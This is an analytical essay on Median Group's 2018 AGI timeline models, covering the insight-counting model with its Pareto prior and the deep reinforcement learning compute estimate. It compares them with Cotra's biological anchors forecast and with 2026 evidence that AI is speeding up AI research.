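# Bryce Hidysmith and Median Group's models of when AGI might arrive

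## Median Group, Bryce Hidysmith and the 2018 insight model

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Forecasters usually give a timeline as the probability that AGI will arrive by each of several years, such as 2030 and 2050. Some rely on considered judgment, while others calculate the dates from an explicit model whose inputs a reader can inspect and change. Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023), in *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*, compared ten forecasts of both kinds for the research group Epoch AI. The median dates, by which each forecast put the chance at 50%, ranged from 2039 to some time after the year 3000. The latest date came from a model that Median Group published in 2018.

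Median Group is a small non-profit that studies global catastrophic risks. It began around the start of 2018 with researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that works on the mathematics of safe AI; Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work; and Numerai, a hedge fund built on machine learning. Its early projects also covered forest fires and the effects of climate change on geopolitics. It published two rough models about AI in 2018. For one, it counted the major technical insights in the history of the field to estimate how many are still missing. For the other, it considered whether deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, could produce AGI given enough computing power.

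Bryce Hidysmith's part in this work is hard to establish. An annual review of AI safety research for donors, published in December 2018, credited the insight model to "Taylor et al." without naming the co-authors. Epoch AI's review refers only to "the authors", and forum posts about the model credit Median Group as a body. None of these sources mentions Hidysmith or gives Hidysmith's view on when AGI will arrive. On this evidence, the models can be attributed only to Median Group.

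### The list of insights

For the insight model, Median Group listed major technical insights that had contributed to AI and recorded who discovered each one. The forum post *More Insight Timelines* calls the result impressive and describes it as a timeline of all the insights that current AI required, going back to China's Han dynasty, roughly two thousand years ago.

Such a list needs a cut-off to exclude minor improvements. According to Epoch AI, Median Group included only discoveries that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a neural network design from 1997 that can retain information over long sequences, and for years it was the standard tool for speech and translation. It is a sensible threshold because most people in the field would agree that it was important, but few would call it the field's most important discovery.

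An insight must meet a definition as well as the size cut-off. The revised model's page, reproduced in the forum post *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, defines insights as "fundamental advances in our understanding" that let AI do more without using more resources. A new network design that translates better than the old one on the same chips would be an insight. A company that gets better translations by renting ten times as many chips has not produced one, because the improvement came from more resources rather than new understanding. Median Group presented the definition as an attempt to separate these two sources of progress.

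There is a strong premise behind this. Median Group held that computing power is expensive and finite, and that allocating it well would not be enough to keep AI advancing unless computing itself went through some fundamental improvement. New ideas had to come. The author of the forum post shared that belief at the time. A reader who rejects it has little use for the rest of the model, because if someone could build AGI by scaling up methods already known in 2018, the number of missing insights in 2018 was zero and there was nothing left to count. (Median Group's other model of that year explores more or less this possibility.)

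Median Group then looked at how quickly the insights on its list had come, and found a roughly constant rate since 1945. A plot of the running total against the year is close to a straight line. The December 2018 review rightly called this surprising. AI grew from a handful of mathematicians to a global industry over those decades, yet the number of big ideas per decade apparently stayed about the same.

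### From a count to a date

If the field took 73 years, from 1945 to 2018, to find a fraction f of the insights needed for AGI, and it continues at the same rate, finding the rest will take another 73 × (1/f − 1) years. Someone who thought in 2018 that the field had 90% of the insights should therefore have expected the last one about eight years later, in 2026. The date would be 2036 at 80%, 2091 at 50% and 2675 at 10%.

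Median Group says the user supplies only this guess, the percentage of AI discoveries already made, and the model calculates how long it would take to complete AI research. AGI might well arrive before researchers have discovered everything about AI. In that case, the relevant input is the percentage already found of the insights needed for AGI, not of all possible AI insights. The total number of possible insights is at least as large as the number needed for AGI, and using a larger total makes the forecast later.

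Hardly anyone can defend a single percentage, though, and a forecast should reflect that uncertainty. According to Epoch AI, users of the model can either specify their own probabilities for how far along the field is or use a Pareto distribution.

A Pareto distribution is a probability distribution with a long tail. Here, n is the number of insights found by 2018, and N is the total that AGI needs. The Pareto assumption is that, given that n insights have not been enough, the chance of N exceeding some larger number x is (n/x)^a, where the exponent a is positive. With a = 1, AGI has a one-in-two chance of needing more than twice as many insights as had been found by 2018, a one-in-four chance of needing more than four times as many, and a one-in-ten chance of needing more than ten times as many. A larger exponent makes it less likely that AGI needs many more insights.

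This implies a belief about the fraction already found, which is n/N. The chance that the fraction is below some value y is y^a. With a = 1, every fraction from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which expresses almost no knowledge about it. With a = 2, the user thinks most of the work is probably done, and the median fraction is 71%.

Now put the two pieces together. At a constant rate, s more years of research multiply the stock of insights by (73 + s)/73. The chance that the last insight arrives within s years of 2018 is then

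1 − (73/(73 + s))^a.

The table shows this calculation for four exponents. The figures are illustrative and are not Median Group's published results. They use the simplest version of the assumptions, with the count starting from zero in 1945.

| Exponent a | Chance that AGI needs more than twice the insights found by 2018 | Chance by 2026 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
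| 0.23 | 85% | 2% | 8% | 16% | about 3430 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 5% | 17% | 31% | 2237 |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 30% | 53% | 2091 |
| 2 | 25% | 19% | 52% | 78% | 2048 |

Epoch AI reports that the insight model gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with the 10% mark at 2060 and a median after 3000. The first row is included because an exponent of about 0.23 in the formula above gives results close to all of these. I back-calculated the 0.23, and Epoch AI filled in some of the figures in its tables by fitting a curve, so Median Group's own setting may have been somewhat different. The exponent still makes the output easier to judge, because it shows what one has to believe to get a median after 3000. One has to believe that there is an 85% chance that the field had less than half of what it needed in 2018, and that the median estimate of what it had is about 5%.

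That may have been right, but the list of insights provides no evidence either way. It shows how many insights have been found and how quickly, but not how many are needed in total, because nobody has yet built an AGI and counted the insights it required. To estimate the exponent from data, one would want a set of finished projects, such as powered flight or the atomic bomb, each with its own list of necessary insights. One would then still have to argue that AGI is comparable to those projects.

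The insight model's forecast depends heavily on the value of a. Epoch AI's review also covers the best-known compute-based forecast, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain and when someone could afford it. Cotra's model uses entirely different evidence and gives probabilities of 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. With a = 2, the insight formula gives 52% and 78% for the same years, though its probability for 2030 is 26%, compared with Cotra's 8%. Changing a can move the insight model's forecast from near Cotra's to a thousand years away from it, even if the list of insights stays the same.

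The Pareto distribution also pushes the forecast later if insights keep coming at the old rate and AGI does not arrive, because each new insight that turns out not to be the last is evidence that the total is large. With a = 1, the median arrival date moves two years later for every year that passes, and with a = 2 it moves about 1.4 years later. Epoch AI notes a similar effect in another model it reviewed, which forecasts the next great change in the mode of economic production. Waiting times in that model are much longer with a Pareto distribution than with an exponential one, because the Pareto has a fatter tail. Choosing a long-tailed distribution is therefore a substantive assumption that past progress tells us little about how much remains, and a user makes it before choosing any exponent.

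Median Group's model was interactive, so users who found the default prior absurd could replace it. That is a fair answer to the charge of hiding an assumption, but it also means that the headline median, which falls after the year 3000, should carry very little weight on its own. When asked to divide their trust among five explicit models, eight Epoch AI staff members gave the insight model 0.03 on average, compared with 0.50 for Cotra's. Two of them gave the insight model zero, and the highest weight anyone gave it was 0.15.

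### Counting insights as equals

Other readers were more favorable. The December 2018 reviewer liked the method, which was new to them, but thought Median Group was too new to have a track record. A commenter under *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* thought that building readable models of quantities that matter for the long-term future, and grounding them in some data, was among the most valuable things people could do at the margin. The commenter had not yet looked at the model in detail, so the praise was for this type of work in general. The model still deserves it, because readers can see exactly where they disagree, while many forecasts give a date without showing any reasoning.

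One obvious weakness is that the model counts every insight equally. The LSTM is the minimum for entry, so the list presumably runs from insights about as important as the LSTM to far more important ones. *More Insight Timelines* proposes a similar list for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, with judgments of each insight's relative importance. The case for weighting the original list is just as good. Equal counting does no harm as long as the mix of large and small insights stays the same over time. If the early decades supplied most of the largest insights and later ones mostly supplied insights that barely qualified, then real progress slowed while the count rose in a straight line, and the model's dates are too early.

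The model also requires deciding what counts as a single insight. In the forum thread *What were the biggest discoveries innovations in AI and ML*, somebody asked for an independent list of important developments in AI, theoretical or practical. One person pointed to Median Group's document. Other answers included AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, and its successor AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi without human games to copy. Someone suggested in reply that these two should be a single entry. They might be, but one could as easily count AlphaGo as three insights by separating the tree search, the networks that judge positions and the training by self-play. Splitting every insight in two would not change the formula's answer, since the count of insights found and the rate would both double. Splitting recent work more finely than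 old work would change it, and it is natural to do that with work one remembers in detail.

The same thread shows that insights can be hard to separate from resources. One person answered that the current boom rests on two advances: an efficient method for working out how to adjust every connection in a neural network, and the use of graphics chips for the computation. The method is plainly an insight on Median Group's definition. The chips are harder to classify. Realising that hardware built for video games suited neural networks was an idea that got more out of a given budget, but its effect was to make far more computation available. The thread also mentions AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. AlexNet owed its success to known methods, a large dataset and two graphics cards. A list that leaves out such episodes will miss many of the events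 that people in the field regard as turning points.

The list goes back to the Han dynasty, so the stock of insights in 1945 was above zero, but the table above is calculated from a stock of zero. If, for illustration, a quarter of the entries on the 2018 list were older than 1945, the stock in 2018 would equal about 97 years of discovery at the post-war rate, not 73. With a = 1, the median would move from 2091 to 2115 and the chance of AGI by 2026 would fall from 10% to about 8%. This correction is much smaller than the effect of changing the exponent.

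### Hindsight and the flat line

The constant rate is the model's only empirical finding, so it needs the most scrutiny. Median Group compiled its list of insights in 2018. It is fairly easy to judge whether an idea from 1960 was as significant as the LSTM, because almost sixty years of research show whether others built on it, but an idea from 2016 had no such record. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was about a year old when the list was compiled, and careful people could have disagreed widely about its importance. Compilers who wait for proof of importance will undercount insights from the last decade or so, which can make a rising rate look constant.

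Suppose the true rate doubled in 2008 and the compilers failed to notice. The stock of insights in 2018 would then be a little larger than they thought, and the field would be adding to it twice as fast. With a = 1, the median would fall from 2091 to about 2060, and the chance of AGI by 2026 would rise from 10% to 16%. Hindsight can also distort in the other direction, since people overrate what they have just read. It is unclear which bias was stronger in 2018. The forum answer that pointed to Median Group's list also linked to a question on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, about whether the growth of insights would stay linear in 2019. A single year is a weak test of a seven-decade trend, particularly when the importance of that year's ideas will not be clear for some time.

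A steady rate of insights also has to fit with the growth of the field. AI Impacts, a project that studies trends in AI development, found that attendance at six of the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, nearly quadrupling to 27,396. Attendance is a crude measure of research effort, since recruiters and students also go to conferences, but the field clearly grew. If the number of insights per year stayed flat, the number per researcher must have dropped steeply.

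One explanation is that the easy ideas were found first, so each new insight takes more people than the last, and growth in the workforce has roughly offset the growing difficulty. Another is that the people who joined the field mostly did other work, such as applying known methods to products. The flat line may also come from the way people make lists. Someone writing a history of a field tends to pick a handful of milestones for each decade, however many people were working in it, and the standard "as significant as the LSTM" is vague enough to allow this.

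These explanations imply different futures. Epoch AI points out that assuming a steady rate of insights could be too optimistic, if researchers have been making the easiest discoveries first, or too pessimistic, if more investment and better research methods speed up discovery. The formula gives a rough size for each error. If the rate grows by 21% a year from 2018 onwards, in step with conference attendance, the median for a = 1 moves from 2091 to 2032. If it instead shrinks by 2% a year, because the remaining ideas are harder and the workforce stops growing, the field would only ever find about as many more insights as 50 years at the old rate would produce. The chance of ever reaching AGI would then level off at 41%, so there would be no median date.

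Neither of these is a forecast. If the rate of discovery really has been flat for seventy years, that is evidence against assuming it will suddenly keep pace with the size of the field. But the rate may have been flat only because two opposing trends happened to balance. In that case, it will stay flat only as long as they balance, and AI systems that do research themselves are one obvious thing that could upset that.

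## The 2018 estimate for AGI by deep reinforcement learning

Median Group's other 2018 model, *Feasibility of Training an AGI using Deep Reinforcement Learning: A Very Rough Estimate*, examines whether more computing power could be enough for AGI, a possibility that the insight model sets aside. Somebody had presented the group with a scenario in which AGI arrives in the near future. The group found the approach surprising, so it built a rough model to see whether the scenario was feasible.

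The group's summary does not identify the person or describe the scenario in detail, and it gives no date or probability for AGI. Median Group warned readers not to treat the result as a rigorous estimate and hoped only that it would give a loose sense of the quantities involved. The group put the code and data in a public repository, where anyone could change a number or restructure the model.

The scenario was not unusual for its time. Turchin's *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI* collected several examples of other people discussing early AGI. In 2017 MIRI, where some of Median Group's researchers came from, raised its probability that AGI would arrive within two decades, though it gave no figures. In November 2018 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, said that the company had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that near-term AGI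 was a serious possibility.

### Why Go was the yardstick

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned Go by reinforcement learning alone, without studying human games. It played against itself millions of times with winning as the reward, and training adjusted its neural network to favor the moves and positions that led to wins.

Much of that procedure would work for other tasks. In principle, one could put a bigger network in a richer environment, reward it for succeeding at the things people do, and keep training it until it could do all of them. Whether this is practical depends largely on how much compute, or calculation, the training takes.

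AlphaGo was a natural starting point because it had beaten the best human players and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had a roughly known training cost. AlphaGo was also close to the frontier of AI. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) used OpenAI figures in which AlphaGo Zero was the largest AI experiment to date, with 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet six years earlier. Over that period, the compute used in the largest experiments had doubled every 3.5 months.

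To get from Go to AGI, Median Group had to guess the difficulty parameter, which is how much harder real life is to learn than Go. A Go player can see the whole board, the rules never change, and every game ends with a clear result. Somebody running a business has incomplete information and may wait years to find out whether a decision was good, if they ever do. A computer can also simulate Go exactly and play thousands of games at once, but nobody has an exact simulator of a business, and more chips don't make real customers respond faster.

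Carey's article shows how one might estimate a small part of this. Carey first asked when an AI experiment would use as much compute as it takes to run a human brain for 18 years. The answer depended on how much calculation one thinks the brain does. On the lowest estimates, experiments had already passed this point by 2018, and on the middle estimates they would reach it within 3.5 years. On the highest estimates, which include the brain's chemistry in detail, they would not reach it before rising costs ended the growth in compute.

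One objection is that AI systems learn more slowly than people. To address this, AI Impacts published a second milestone in the same article, based on the number of games AlphaGo Zero had played. *On AI and Compute* describes this milestone as replacing the 18 years with 300. That requires about 17 times as much compute, or four more doublings, which would take only 14 months on the trend of the time. However, the correction accounts only for the amount of experience. If a year of ordinary life is harder to learn from than a year of Go, the true difficulty parameter is larger, and AlphaGo Zero's record can't be used to estimate how much larger.

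### What a wrong guess costs

The difficulty parameter is hard to estimate and affects the model's result to some extent. Median Group let readers change its guess if they disagreed. A simplified calculation that uses none of Median Group's figures shows how much the choice matters.

Suppose that a training run the size of AlphaGo's is affordable today, and that AGI would take d times as much compute. If affordable compute doubles every D years, the wait is

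D × log₂(d) years.

When d is 1,000, compute has to double about ten times, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. That takes five years if affordable compute doubles every six months and twenty years if it doubles every two years. The table includes larger values of d and adds the trend that Carey described.

| Compute needed, relative to AlphaGo | Doublings | Wait if compute doubles every 3.5 months | Every 6 months | Every 2 years |
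|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 10 | 3 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| 1 million times | 20 | 6 years | 10 years | 40 years |
| 1 billion times | 30 | 9 years | 15 years | 60 years |
| 1 trillion times | 40 | 12 years | 20 years | 80 years |

Because compute grows exponentially, a large error in the difficulty estimate changes the predicted arrival date less than one might expect. Underestimating the difficulty by a factor of a thousand makes the date wrong by only three years in the fastest column, but by twenty years in the slowest. How much the difficulty parameter matters therefore depends on how fast compute grows.

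The growth rate in the fastest column could not last, because budgets cannot keep growing that fast. Carey thought that economic limits would end the trend within about ten years, after which growth would depend on the slower improvement of computer chips. If the trend had lasted six more years and compute had then doubled every two years, the trillion-fold case would have taken about 45 years instead of 12. The thousand-fold case would not have changed, because it would have been complete before the slowdown.

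### Later forecasts from compute

Daniel Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) estimated how large training runs could become. Dewey assumed budgets of $1 billion to $100 billion and large falls in the price of compute, and arrived at 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ calculations per run over the next 20 to 50 years. Dewey put AlphaGo Zero's cost at a few million dollars, at about 10¹⁷ calculations per dollar. If the cost was $3 million, the future runs would be between 30,000 and 30 billion times larger than AlphaGo Zero's, and a difficulty parameter above that range would put AGI out of their reach. Dewey concluded that such runs had a reasonable chance of matching human abilities on all but the hardest tasks to train. One point counts against the 2018 scenario: Dewey listed reinforcement learning with very long episodes as an example of a task with rare, poor feedback, which needs far more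 data for a network of a given size. Dewey assumed no major improvement in algorithms, and noted a year later that the estimate already felt out of date.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) has a much closer counterpart to the difficulty parameter. It estimates the training compute for "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In the part of the report based on neural networks, Cotra multiplied the calculations the system performs per second of experience, the length of experience behind each useful piece of feedback (the "effective horizon length"), and the number of such pieces it needs. The horizon might be a single word for learning to write grammatical English, or years for abilities that evolution shaped over whole generations. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from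 one second to several years plausible, so her median estimates ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ calculations. Horizon length is an improvement on a general guess about "real life" because people can argue about it task by task, but Cotra still had to guess its value for AGI.

### One wrong parameter in a detailed model

Cotra's central forecast put transformative AI in the 2050s, which now looks too late. The writer Scott Alexander examined why in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly compute would get cheaper. Her large mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. She expected methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%.

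Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet's 2012 performance with 44 times less training compute. The requirement had therefore halved about every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, since researchers could not work on it as directly as on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models, in which the compute requirement halves every six to eight months. At that rate, better algorithms alone would make up for a thousand-fold error in the difficulty parameter within five to seven years.

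Effective compute, which counts both more hardware and better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year. Cotra had expected 3.6-fold, as had Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023. A trillion-fold increase takes about 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual rate. Davidson had moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043 by allowing for AI that speeds up AI research. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version in 2025, the date moved to 2030.

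A mistake about how much compute AGI needs adds or removes a fixed number of doublings, while a mistake about how fast compute or algorithms improve changes how long every doubling takes. Alexander found that removing all of Cotra's anchors except the most plausible one barely changed her forecast. Both kinds of error could affect the 2018 model. Even a perfect guess about the relative difficulty of real life and Go would have given the wrong date if compute or algorithms then improved at an unexpected rate.

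Some readers thought Alexander had been too generous. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that the method itself was at fault. A chain of rough guesses works when each is wrong by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel. With five such guesses, the answer will typically be within a factor of five. If one guess has no connection to reality, the result is unreliable however good the others are, and averaging several bad guesses does not help. This objection applies more strongly to the 2018 estimate than to Cotra's, because she could at least compare several ways of estimating the same quantity, whereas the difficulty parameter is a single number for something nobody had measured.

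AlphaGo has one advantage over some of Cotra's reference points. It was a recent AI system, so an estimate based on it at least depended on what AI could do in 2018. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* noticed that Cotra had put the algorithms of 2020 at roughly 300 times worse than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier, when AI was far weaker.

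A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have settled Cotra's conclusion in advance. If she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander thought this unlikely, because she had so little research on algorithmic progress to choose from. The commenter replied that Cotra must have had some freedom, since she later shortened her forecast through about five other changes. It is hard to tell whether any particular forecaster has done this. The risk is greatest where evidence constrains a number least, because a modeler who can choose any difficulty from a thousand to a trillion can get almost any date.

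### Reinforcement learning on top of language models

The leading models of 2025 and 2026 use deep reinforcement learning, but they do not start from nothing as AlphaGo Zero did. Developers first train a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can already write, program and answer questions. Developers then give the model problems to attempt and reward it for good answers.

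Pretraining removes one of the main obstacles to the 2018 scenario. An untrained network that produces random characters will essentially never write a working program, so it will never receive a reward to learn from. A pretrained model succeeds some of the time, and reinforcement learning can make those successes more frequent. Text also provides much more feedback, because the network can be scored on its prediction of every word in a book, while a long attempt at a task may end in a single success or failure. One commenter under *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* estimated that current reinforcement learning is a thousand to a million times less efficient than pretraining. The commenter didn't explain the figures, so they are not worth much, but one would expect reinforcement learning to be less efficient.

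In 2020, Cotra described a training method close to today's, using customer service as her example. A developer would train a language model on text from the internet, then on transcripts of calls, and finally improve it by reinforcement learning from people's ratings. The original AlphaGo was trained in a similar way, first on human games and then by playing against itself. It is therefore a better guide to today's models than AlphaGo Zero, which seemed more impressive because it needed no human examples.

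The change also makes the difficulty parameter hard to check, even in hindsight. The parameter was a guess at how hard it would be for a network to learn about real life through reward. Developers found that a network could learn much of this from text instead, so they have had little reason to test the guess.

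## The revised insight model and the record up to 2026

Median Group later released a second interactive version of the insight model. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* links to both versions but does not say who made the revision or how the list, the formula and the resulting dates changed.

The case for counting insights depends on two premises. Insight and compute must be separate sources of progress, so that a forecaster can leave compute aside, and insights must keep arriving at roughly the rate they always have. Both premises were easier to believe in 2018 than they are now.

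### Jessica Taylor's later views

Jessica Taylor, whom the December 2018 review credited with the insight model, called short timelines a scam in a 2019 essay. The argument was mostly about incentives, since entrepreneurs who promise quick results tend to raise more money than those who don't. Taylor's example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project received 1.3 billion euros, and by 2013 many people already considered it a failure. Taylor was also suspicious of people who said that AGI was near but that their reasons were too dangerous to share, since nobody can check a secret argument.

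Some readers objected to the word "scam", because a person can be biased and still sincere. One thought the same method could have produced an equally good essay about bias towards late dates. Another described what that bias might look like, saying that researchers who had lived through earlier collapses in AI funding feared hype, and that prominent figures such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had publicly said AGI was far away. Taylor accepted that there was also pressure towards mainstream opinion, and thought a forecaster could allow for it along with the other distortions.

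Taylor also said that the essay would have been very different, or would not have existed, if the technical arguments for early AGI had any merit. Those arguments are therefore central, because knowing people's incentives can help a reader judge how far to discount their claims about AGI, but not when it will arrive. Six years later, one of the commenters who had worried about hype returned to the discussion and admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical effects. The commenter now thought that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that others underrated it.

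Taylor was still skeptical around the end of 2023, when someone asked in the forum thread *would you have a baby in 2024* whether the speed of AI progress was a reason not to have children. A user whom others called Jessica, evidently Taylor, expected no superintelligence within 30 years. Taylor meant AI that could build everything it needed to run on, grow quickly and take over the solar system, a far more demanding milestone than AGI. Taylor also doubted that AI would fully automate programming in that time. Taylor thought AI did best on problems that resemble schoolwork, where everything relevant is on the page, and worse at work such as sales, where people rely on unrecorded dealings with customers.

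When someone asked for a summary of these views, Taylor pointed to Median Group's two 2018 models. That person then asked whether Taylor's timelines were the same as in 2018, but the thread contains no reply. Neither discussion mentions a forecast by Bryce Hidysmith.

The question was fair because the insight model has no input for what AI can do. Between 2018 and 2023, AI learned to write essays and working programs. With an exponent of 1, the formula would have moved the median from 2091 to 2101 over that period, simply because AGI had not arrived. After seeing the new systems, a user could enter a higher percentage of insights already found, but the evidence for that change would be their impression of the systems, not the list of insights.

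### Insight and compute since 2018

Compute is still expensive and finite, as Median Group said, but companies kept buying much more of it. Based on the measurements in Scott Alexander's review of the biological anchors forecast, the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute is roughly a factor of three from better methods multiplied by a factor of 3.6 from larger budgets and cheaper chips. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for about 46% of the growth and compute for about 54%.

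Median Group was therefore right that new ideas would matter a great deal, but a forecast that leaves out compute omits about half of what drove progress. The figures also don't show whether the better methods were insights by Median Group's standard. A tripling in efficiency could come from one idea as important as the LSTM or from two hundred small adjustments, and the list would include only the large idea.

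These percentages also make the division look cleaner than it is. Estimates of progress in methods depend on which test of ability researchers choose, as the large gap between image recognition and frontier language models showed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had to deal with this problem in their own forecasting model. They work at the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

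In that August update, the AI Futures Project began showing its forecasts on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters had come to doubt that training compute could be treated as a single number that determines what a system can do. Their model still separates two sources of progress. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points, and software research adds more points each year at any given level of compute. The forecasters assumed this separation and did not measure it.

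They also changed the model so that a company has to train a new system before it benefits from a better method. This made very sudden jumps in ability less likely. A count of insights is incomplete even if everyone agrees on the list, because a company cannot do much with a good idea if it has no spare chips, and having ten times as many chips also lets it test far more ideas.

The separation between insight and compute becomes even weaker once AI systems do research. A company can then use compute to run AI researchers, which may find ways to get more from the same compute. Such a finding would be an insight under Median Group's definition, even though the company got it by using compute.

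### AI systems as researchers

The best evidence on how much this already matters is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team studied training compute, staffing, employee surveys, and internal performance data for released and unreleased models. It also interviewed roughly 15 employees.

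Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

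This is a serious problem for the assumption of a constant rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, connects the result to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic crosses the threshold when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than more compute or other inputs. Anthropic had said in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, took no part in the assessment but thinks the company has already crossed the threshold.

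Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. For the insight model, 1.4 may be the more relevant figure, because Median Group's list covers the whole field. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year ago. That description is broader than the evidence, much of which concerns tasks with clear answers.

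Outsiders cannot check most of it, either, so they have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Even so, a faster rate could change Median Group's forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by 1.7 times. (If the total speed-up is 2 and AI's share is 80% on a multiplicative scale, AI's part is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) They also consider a figure of 1.2 for May 2026. If growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months continued, the pace would double every year.

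The next table extends the insight formula past 2026, when the stock of insights would equal 81 years of discovery at the old rate. It gives the median year for AGI under four assumptions about what happens next. These dates are illustrations, and they treat the pace of AI progress as if it were the rate of insights.

| Exponent a | Old rate continues | Twice the old rate | Twice, then doubling every two years | Twice, then doubling every year |
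|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | about 3590 | about 2810 | 2042 | 2035 |
| 1 | 2107 | 2067 | 2034 | 2031 |
| 2 | 2060 | 2043 | 2032 | 2030 |

If the rate of finding insights doubles only once, the medians for different exponents still differ by more than seven centuries. If it keeps doubling every year, they differ by five years. The guess about how many insights are missing, which dominated the 2018 forecast, then matters much less than the guess about how long the acceleration can last. In the first row, the field would have to be finding insights about a thousand times as fast by 2035 as it did before 2026. With an exponent of 1, it would have to reach about 58 times the old rate, which is still far beyond anything METR measured.

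A defender of the constant rate could reply that METR measured scores, not ideas. AI systems may be very good at finding small improvements, while insights as significant as the LSTM still arrive a few times a decade. If so, the line on Median Group's chart would stay straight but become less useful, because AI would be getting better much faster while insights kept accumulating at the same rate.

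The reply is stronger if AI systems cannot find the missing insights. Whether they can depends largely on what forecasters call research taste, the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Halstead cited preliminary results from the group P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans on this ability. However, the tasks had answers that the researchers could verify, and the value of a new research direction may take years to become clear.

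Halstead also described how progress could slow. Research needs technical skill and also AI systems that reason soundly about evidence and do what their users intend. If technical skill improves quickly but reliability doesn't, reliability will become the limit, and further gains in skill will add less and less. Forecasts that extend the current trend assume this will not happen soon.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

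The AI Futures Project forecasts several easily confused milestones. "Automated Coder" is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. "Superhuman AI Researcher" is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This last milestone is the closest to AGI, but it is a higher bar because most people are not top experts at anything.

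AI Futures Project at first used METR's "time horizon" to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. Time horizon is the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the resulting medians as mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Eli Lifland. But nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace a company's engineers, so in August the forecasters added two other methods, one based on revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

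Coding uplift allows a simple calculation. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift at which AI could replace the engineers, and D is the doubling time, the wait is

D × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. These estimates imply 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

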